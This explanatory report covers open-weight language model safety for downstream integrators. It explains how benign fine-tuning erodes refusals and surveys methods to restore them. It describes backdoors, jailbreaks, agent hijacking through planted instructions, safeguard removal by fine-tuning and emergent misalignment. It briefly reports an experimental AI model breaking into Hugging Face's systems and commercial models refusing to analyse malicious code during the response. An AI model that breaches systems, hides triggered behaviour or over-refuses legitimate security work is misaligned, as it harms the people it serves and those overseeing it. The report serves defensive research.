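# Which safety properties downstream integrators can repair in open-weight models

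## What does a company receive when it downloads an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which take in and produce text. Businesses use them to answer customers, write software and search documents. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet.

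A company that downloads a model's weights takes on much of the safety work that the developer of a closed model would do for its customers. How much of that work the company can do depends on what the download includes.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses numbers called weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The file contains numbers and no written rules, so a programmer can't fix the model's misbehavior by correcting a line.

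The developer sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that removing it afterwards is difficult. After pretraining, the model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it on examples of requests and good answers (instruction training) and trains it to decline certain requests (safety training). These two kinds of training often overlap. They produce the instruct model, which is the version most product builders start from and the natural reference point for measuring any later loss of safety.

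Training can continue after a model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Each saved version of a model's weights is called a checkpoint, and two checkpoints with nearly the same name can behave differently.

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. Fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model, or it can leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that the user can attach or remove. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a grid of weights W, LoRA trains two thin grids, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has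 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter for W contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

The download seldom includes what a company would need to repeat the earlier stages. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, notes that "open source" is an imprecise shorthand for these models because their developers don't usually publish the training data or code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, a company cannot inspect what its model learned from or rerun pretraining with the worrying parts left out.

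### The supply chain

Suppose a furniture retailer wants an assistant that answers questions about deliveries and returns. An upstream developer has trained a model and released its weights. A small software firm has made a fine-tuned derivative by training that model further on customer-service conversations, and has published it. The retailer picks the derivative, trains an adapter on its own past chats, connects the model to its order database and gives it a tool for issuing refunds. The retailer is the integrator, which is the company or public body that builds a released model into its own product or service, with or without altering it.

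If the retailer lacks suitable hardware, it can pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) tracks the start-ups Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as indicators of this market, and thinks Amazon and Microsoft probably have a large share of it too. A developer may also host its own model, and many integrators will skip the derivative and start from the instruct model.

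Open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues argue that this gives any single participant more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to determine who is accountable. If the retailer's assistant gives a customer dangerous advice about a gas heater, the cause may lie in the pretraining data, the software firm's fine-tuning or the retailer's own adapter, and the retailer has direct knowledge only of the adapter.

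Businesses accept this because open-weight models are often cheaper and because, as Hedlin notes, they can adapt the models to specific tasks and keep confidential data on systems they control. Use grew quickly in 2026. The software company Databricks runs a gateway that connects businesses to AI models, and the open-weight share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). That share measures the volume of text and counts only models Databricks hosts, so it does not show what proportion of companies have switched. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that on a similar gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Their share of tokens there had passed 70% by October,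 according to heise online (2026). The platforms serve different customers, which may explain some of the difference between their figures, and Lambert calls all existing measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

The best open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. The estimate depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Even by the longer estimate, integrators get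 models about as capable as those near the frontier less than a year earlier, along with whatever hazardous knowledge such models contain.

### What travels with the weights and what stays behind

The downloaded file contains everything that training put into the model. The retailer gets the knowledge from pretraining, both useful and dangerous, though it needs little of that knowledge to discuss sofas. It gets whatever trained refusals survived the software firm's fine-tuning. It gets tendencies, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. It also gets any hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored model can pass the retailer's tests for months if nobody types the trigger.

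The protections that a developer runs around a closed model stay on the developer's servers. These commonly include filters, which are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Because customers must use the developer's own service, the developer can also check who they are, watch for misuse and close accounts that break its rules. A developer may publish a filter along with its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues consider this valuable but add that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off, though the retailer is more likely to fail by never switching it on. If the retailer rents the model from a host, the host can also filter or monitor its use but may choose not to, so the retailer has to find out whether it does.

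The upstream developer also gives up the power to recall or patch the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it and publish a better version, but it could not withdraw or fix the copies already on other people's machines. A corrected release helps the retailer only if someone there notices it, installs it and retrains the adapter, because an adapter made for the old weights may work badly with the new ones.

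### The integrator's four levers

An integrator can alter the weights by fine-tuning the whole model, adding an adapter, or making more targeted edits. This is its only option that changes the model itself. The retailer might train the assistant to decline medical questions, or try to restore refusals that the software firm's fine-tuning weakened.

The company can add filters around the model. A classifier that screens inputs might stop a customer's message asking for instructions to make a weapon, and another that screens outputs might stop an answer containing someone else's address.

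The company can limit what the system may do. The software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent, able to take actions as well as write text, is called a harness. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the harness, because an agent that can open files or run code can do far more than answer a dangerous question. Avijit Ghosh of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and the use of sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The retailer could let its assistant read only the signed-in customer's orders, and cap refunds at £50 unless an employee approves. This cap holds whatever the model writes, as long as ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot change it.

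Finally, the integrator can keep logs, look for odd patterns, suspend abusive accounts and turn the assistant off when something goes wrong. This monitoring often catches a problem only after the first harm, but it gives the retailer a version of the oversight that a closed model's developer would have kept for itself. Because the retailer controls its own service, it can also withdraw or replace the model there.

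### What counts as a repair

Saying that an integrator has "repaired" a model means little without also saying which property was repaired and whom the repair must hold against. Refusing harmful requests, withstanding planted instructions, lacking a piece of dangerous knowledge and being free of backdoors are separate properties, and success with one is poor evidence about the others.

Ordinary users don't try to defeat the safeguards, but they can still come to harm, for example when someone mentions suicidal thoughts to a customer-service assistant and it responds badly. A repair meant to protect them has to work on the things people normally type.

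An outside attacker deliberately tries to misuse the model, but can reach it only through the product. The attacker may try hundreds of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. If the assistant reads emails or product reviews, the attacker can also plant instructions in them, which is called agent hijacking. These attacks all pass through a system that the retailer runs, so the attacker cannot remove the filter or raise the refund limit by asking, and leaves traces in the logs.

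Someone who holds the weights faces none of those obstacles. On a private machine, there is no filter unless the weight holder installs one, and the retailer has no logs of what happens there. The model's trained refusals are also vulnerable. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, tamper resistance can only increase the amount of fine-tuning or data required.

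The same repair can therefore be good enough against ordinary users and outside attackers but worthless against weight holders. This would be true even if integrators had far better tools. Suppose the retailer could erase all knowledge of explosives from its copy so that nobody could ever train it back in. A person who wanted that knowledge would download the original, which the upstream developer had already released to everyone. The retailer's shop would be safer, but only the upstream developer could have changed what the public can download, and only before release.

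The retailer does sometimes need to worry about weight holders. If it puts a small model inside a phone app, a determined customer may extract the weights and become a weight holder. If its fine-tuned copy leaks, any customer details that the model memorised from old chats may leak too. In both cases the weight holder wants the retailer's own copy, so the condition of that copy matters.

Research on these repairs often uses three measures. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Gap recovery is the share of the safety lost in fine-tuning that a repair restores. If an instruct model complies with 5% of harmful requests, a fine-tuned version with 45%, and the repaired version with 15%, the repair has reversed 30 of the 40 percentage points that fine-tuning added, so gap recovery is 75%.

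A model that refuses nearly everything will have a low attack success rate, so the figure means little without the over-refusal rate. Unwanted refusals can obstruct legitimate work. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help investigate, and Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

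## Why does ordinary fine-tuning weaken safety training?

A company can weaken a model's refusals by training it on data that contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and then sent them harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly weakened refusals somewhat less.

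### Later experiments

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such results depend on chance. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each of the same two collections. They repeated every run with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made during training) and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. These runs and a side experiment produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Compliance rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset, but the amount varied. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. A company that fine-tunes and tests only once could therefore easily mistake a lucky result for evidence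 of a good training method.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 7.3% to 63.6%. It also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop most companies would notice. With a LoRA adapter instead, the attack success rate after 100 examples was 2.4%, lower than before tuning. After 5,000 examples it was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, while Llama's MMLU score was still 65.3%. Llama's result after 5,000 examples with LoRA is probably more worrying for an integrator, because the model still does its job well and its ordinary answers give little sign that its safety training has weakened.

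Audio models show the effect too. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless but specially selected audio data raised the jailbreak success rate in three models from single digits to as much as 87.12%. Most of the open-weight text models in these experiments have 8 billion weights or fewer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

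### The first few words of an answer

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested how much of a model's safety depends on these opening words. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version continued a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when they supplied its first five tokens.

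They also compared the two versions' token probabilities and found that safety training had mainly changed those of the first few tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3 models. The pattern is therefore well supported in the models tested, but Bach and colleagues' explanation, that the training signal weakens later in an answer, is more tentative.

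Fine-tuning can easily disturb a shallow safeguard. Training on the furniture retailer's chats teaches its assistant to open with an answer, such as a delivery date, and a small shift towards helpful openings may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this idea by penalising changes to the first five tokens during tuning. Ordinary training on SAMSum, a dataset for summarising conversations, raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate reached only 3.2%, though the summary score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. The penalty reduced performance more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it removed about a quarter of the accuracy gained from tuning. Since protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the damage, changes to those tokens are probably one of its causes.

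### Refusal directions

A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing this direction from the activations made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal.

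Refusal now appears to depend on more than one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of up to five independent directions that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for eleven kinds of refusal and finds typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Even so, steering a model along any of the eleven produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

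The link to fine-tuning is less certain, but drift in the refusal direction seems to be one of several causes of weakened safety training. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that this direction drifts during ordinary tuning, most sharply in the first epoch. They added a penalty on movement along that direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a strong penalty in the early epochs cut the attack success rate after tuning from 61.2% to 20.5%. In Llama-3-8B, a milder penalty throughout training only reduced it from 71.3% to 62.7%.

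Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal survives inside the tuned model, but a stronger compliance signal overtakes it near the output. Copying the final-layer activation from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. In this case, fine-tuning had mostly overridden the safety training without erasing it, which makes later repair more plausible.

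### Why task training reaches the weights behind refusal

A model has billions of weights, and its refusals seem to be sensitive to changes in only a few directions among them. A random change would almost certainly miss those directions, so it is odd that training on maths or customer service should hit them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

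½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is a grid of numbers that measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's safe answers. F is large in just a few directions. The first training steps may avoid them, but the best direction for learning the task changes as the weights move, and the path can bend towards the sensitive directions. Under the conditions that Springer and colleagues set out, the distance moved in those directions grows at least with the square of training time, t². The damage depends on the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling a short training run could multiply the damage by 16.

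The main proof assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly, and it covers only early training. It shows how harmless training can cause damage, but not how much of the damage in real models arises this way. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit the theory reasonably well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. A company that tests an early checkpoint could therefore miss most of the loss.

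A rival explanation is that the damage comes from particular examples whose training updates push directly against safety. Guo and colleagues used one measure of this conflict to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on these examples still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so removing the worst examples helps but leaves most of the problem.

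### Overlap between tuning data and safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests whether safety training wears off faster when the later task data resembles the safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers safety-trained copies of the base Llama-2-7B model themselves, each with examples that were either similar to the later task, dissimilar to it, or random. After fine-tuning, the copies trained on similar examples were up to 10.33 percentage points more vulnerable. Similarity appears to matter, but an effect this size cannot account for the jumps of 50 points or more in other experiments. An integrator also can't do much about the similarity without seeing the upstream developer's data.

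Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken safety training mainly because the answers in the tuning data are unfamiliar to the model in content or style. In a side experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. The training procedure was otherwise the same. Training the model on its own answers weakened its safety far less, and with the Dolly questions the model was safer after one epoch than before. A company could have a model rewrite its training answers, though answers that the model can already produce will teach it fewer new facts.

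### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues recount the experiment that introduced the idea. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave bad answers to questions unrelated to code. This differs from losing refusals because the model can behave badly even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

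The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence of the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, including the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

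Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. The pattern of damage therefore depends partly on the upstream developer's training. They also tried different learning schedules, but found none that clearly reduced the damage elsewhere without making the model worse at the narrow task.

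*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in length between good and bad examples explained most of the models' apparent rapid recovery from misalignment after a few good examples. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back again repeatedly. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, adding an "honesty direction" from the original model to the tuned model's activations was only a partial remedy, lowering the misaligned share from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

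Few companies would deliberately train a model on bad behaviour, but a software firm might do it by accident if it used years of its own code that was full of security holes. The experiments used examples chosen because they showed bad behaviour, so they are weaker evidence about datasets with only a few such examples.

### Prevention during tuning

Du and colleagues compared several preventive steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same 16,659 reasoning and dialogue examples each time. Task accuracy is the model's score on 500 reasoning problems.

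| Training method | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Freezing safety-critical layers | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| Projection of the Safe LoRA type | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Mixing in 1,000 safety examples | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| Early penalty on refusal drift | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| Drift penalty plus safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% |

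Du and colleagues developed the drift penalty themselves, so it might do less well in an independent comparison. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which may overstate the harm.

Mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, is the simplest step. In the table, it prevented almost half of the loss of safety without reducing task performance. Plain harmful requests became much less effective, but one set of jailbreaks worked slightly better than before. Adding more examples doesn't always help. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of worst-grade answers was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, against 31.8% with none. Too many can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

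*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) limits how fine-tuning can change a model's weights. It subtracts the base weights from the instruct weights and treats the difference as a record of what instruction and safety training changed. After someone trains an adapter, the method projects each layer's update onto the space that this difference defines, and replaces the original update with the projected one if the two differ too much. This needs no extra data or training, but the developer must have released both versions of the model. Hsu and colleagues reported almost no loss of safety after Alpaca training, with an average harm score of 1.05 out of 5. In Du and colleagues' harder test, the projection prevented only a third of the safety loss and gave up more than a third of the gain in task accuracy.

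A smaller learning rate makes each training step change the weights less. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. But Fraser and colleagues used the lower of the two rates in that comparison and still saw large safety losses, so a low rate alone is not enough. It can also slow learning of the task. *AsFT* (2025) reports that mixing in safety examples works well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

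### What declines most and what survives

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks more than its refusal of plain harmful requests. In Du and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama-2's average harm score from about 1 to 2.0 and 1.7 on two sets of plain requests, and to 4.3 and 4.5 on two sets of jailbreaks. This may help explain why two papers reported very different attack success rates after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured 3.3% on plain requests, while Du and colleagues measured 51.4% across six tests, four of which used jailbreaks. Their training recipes also differed. A company that tests its model only on plain requests may wrongly conclude that it is still safe.

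How much safety training weakens also depends on the subject of the request. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning most consistently reduced safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well than others.

Fine-tuning barely weakens safety training in some models. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-1.1-7B on conversation summaries, database queries and maths, its attack success rate never rose above 3%, while Llama-2's reached 23.4% after training on the summaries. An integrator can therefore reduce the problem by fine-tuning candidate models in a trial round and comparing their safety before choosing one.

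Fine-tuning can also make a model comply less often with harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues found that OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after training on Alpaca or Dolly. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own protections during or after tuning. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights on its own machines has to supply any such protections itself.

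## Can refusals lost in fine-tuning be restored?

A company can restore most of the refusals that a model lost in fine-tuning, at least for plainly harmful requests. The repaired model often refuses a larger share of harmless requests too. Results are less reliable for fine-tunes downloaded from public sites than for those researchers made for their own experiments.

Integrators still need repair methods even if they take preventive steps during tuning. The furniture retailer can choose how to train its own adapter, but it cannot change how the software firm trained the derivative underneath. Prevention can also fail. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested four preventive methods in *Antidote*, and all of them protected a model less well when the later fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many epochs. Lower learning rates and fewer epochs kept the model safer but could leave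 it worse at its task.

### Retraining on safety examples

The simplest repair is a short extra round of training that includes safety examples. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training lowered the model's average harm score, as rated by GPT-4, to 1.03 out of 5. It took 13 minutes and used 38 GB of GPU memory. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, did about as well but took two hours.

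Bach and colleagues designed a retraining method that also affects the later words of an answer. When the text is harmful, it penalises tokens that the base model favours more than the instruct model does. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, which raised its rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 1.4% to 25.5%. The repair lowered the rate to 1.0%, and the model's score on school maths problems rose from 72.4% to 78.1%.

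The repaired model was still easy to manipulate. When the researchers set the opening words of its answers, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model before any fine-tuning. The repair roughly restored the model's original condition, including a weakness the upstream developer had left.

### Adding back a weight difference

If fine-tuning has moved a model's weights away from safety, a company can try to move them back by addition. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version of this idea RESTA. It computes

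θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ(θ_instruct − θ_unsafe).

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights: θ_tuned for the fine-tuned model, θ_instruct for the original instruct model, and θ_unsafe for a copy of the instruct model that the researchers trained to answer harmful questions, using only 100 examples. The difference in brackets is the safety vector, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.5, is how much of it to add.

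An alternative is to subtract the base model's weights from the instruct model's, as Safe LoRA does. But that difference also includes what the model learned about being helpful, while the unsafe copy should differ from the instruct model mainly in its refusals.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on code, maths and versions of Alpaca in three languages. On three sets of harmful questions, RESTA cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. On a fourth set, the source of the 100 training questions, the rate after LoRA tuning fell from 33.6% to 12.2%.

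### Steering activations at run time

Zhu and colleagues developed SafetyLock, which changes a model's activations during text generation. They ran safe and unsafe answers through the instruct model and looked for the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, whose activations best distinguished the two. For each of the best 24 heads in an 8-billion-parameter model, they subtracted the average activation for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones. SafetyLock adds the resulting directions to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token.

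A company can extract these directions once and reuse them on every fine-tune of the same instruct model. After Alpaca training, SafetyLock reduced the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 42.9% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B, and from 19.2% to 1.8% for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2. It also reduced the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 70–98% to 2–14%.

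### Pruning, quantization and learned correction

Antidote tries to restore refusals by pruning weights. Huang and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it when the model processes harmful examples, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. Across fine-tuning datasets with different shares of harmful examples, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 73.5% to 60.9%, and task accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Pruning didn't help when the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, as the rate of harmful answers was 52.9% with pruning and 52.3% without it. Pruning therefore looks like a poor choice for a company whose ordinary training data has weakened a model's refusals.

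Another method repairs the model during quantization, a step many companies already take to reduce memory use by storing the model's weights at lower precision. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) first trains a simple classifier at each layer of the instruct model to separate harmful from harmless requests. It then chooses quantization settings for the fine-tuned model to keep its activations for harmless requests almost unchanged and push those for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

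Tan and colleagues tested this repair on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training it on Alpaca data in which harmful examples made up 0% to 20%. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and the MMLU score fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. Training on Alpaca without harmful examples had done little damage in this experiment, so the repair had less to fix and reduced the rate from 3.1% to 0.8%. They tested no model with more than 9 billion weights.

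*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an integrator that has downloaded someone else's adapter and has neither the data it was trained on nor any safety data. The researchers trained adapters in pairs, one only on professional material, such as medical or legal text, and the other on the same material plus safety examples. They then trained a neural network, called NeWTral, to turn the first kind of adapter into the second. NeWTral can correct a new adapter in a single pass.

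NeWTral reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and the adapters kept 88% of their specialist knowledge. Adapters trained with safety examples from the start had an attack success rate of 1.4%, so NeWTral closed roughly 83% of the difference. The underlying base models had never learned to refuse, so NeWTral had to add refusals, which is probably harder than restoring lost ones.

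| Repair | Needs the instruct model? | Data | Reported computing needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief safety retraining | No | Harmful requests with refusals | 13 minutes and 38 GB of GPU memory for an 8-billion-weight model |
| RESTA | Yes | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | One short training run per instruct model, then addition |
| SafetyLock | Yes | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | 2–10 minutes per instruct model, then under 0.01 seconds per fine-tune |
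| Antidote | No | 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | One scoring pass, without further training |
| Q-realign | Yes | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | About 40 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card for a 7-billion-weight model |
| NeWTral | No, but needs a translator made for the same base model | None for the user | One pass over the adapter |

The instruct model is usually easy to get because the upstream developer has published it, but the integrator has to know which instruct model its derivative came from. Most of the computing needs are modest because someone can do the compute-heavy part once for each instruct model and share the result.

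RESTA and SafetyLock apply the same correction to every fine-tune of a model, but it is unsettled whether one correction can work for all of them. Arazzi and colleagues found that their adapters for different subjects needed corrections in almost unrelated directions, which suggests that no single correction would suit them all. But their evidence comes from base models, and fine-tunes of an instruct model may still share enough of its refusal behaviour for one correction to help most of them.

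### How the Safety Direction Adapter works

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested the assumption on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Their repair is a small adapter that a company can make once from an instruct model and attach to any of its fine-tunes. For each grid of weights W that it alters, it adds

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW).

W turns one list of numbers into another, which the model adds to its activations. The safety direction v is a column with as many entries as that output, scaled to length 1, and vᵀ is v written as a row. The product vᵀW is a row showing how strongly each input to W contributes to the output along the safety direction. Multiplying v by this row gives a grid with the same shape as W. The number λ sets the strength of the change.

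If the instruct model's W produces an output that extends 5 units along v, the patch with λ = 0.2 adds 1 unit and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. An output of −5 units along v would become −6. The size of the shift therefore depends on the request, whereas SafetyLock adds the same shift to every answer.

To find v, Han and Takahashi calculated the instruct model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, measured just before it began to answer. Their main version does this separately for each layer. It took one or two minutes on a single older GPU for models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of v, so the change fits into the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

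### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi tested 20 derivatives from Hugging Face, spanning four model families, on 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts. They grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100. The first measures resistance to harmful requests, and the second to requests for help with cyberattacks. The third is the share of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model answers, so a higher score means less over-refusal. The fourth is accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

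The table shows the average change in each score, in points. "Tuning" compares the fine-tunes with their instruct model, and "patch" compares the fine-tunes with and without the adapter.

| Family | Change | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Tuning | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| | Patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
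| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | Tuning | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| | Patch | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | Tuning | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −6.0 |
| | Patch | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | Tuning | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −3.6 |
| | Patch | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The effect of fine-tuning on safety varied across these models. In two of the four families, the fine-tunes resisted harmful requests slightly better on average than the instruct model. The most consistent loss was in general ability. The small Qwen models had become far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

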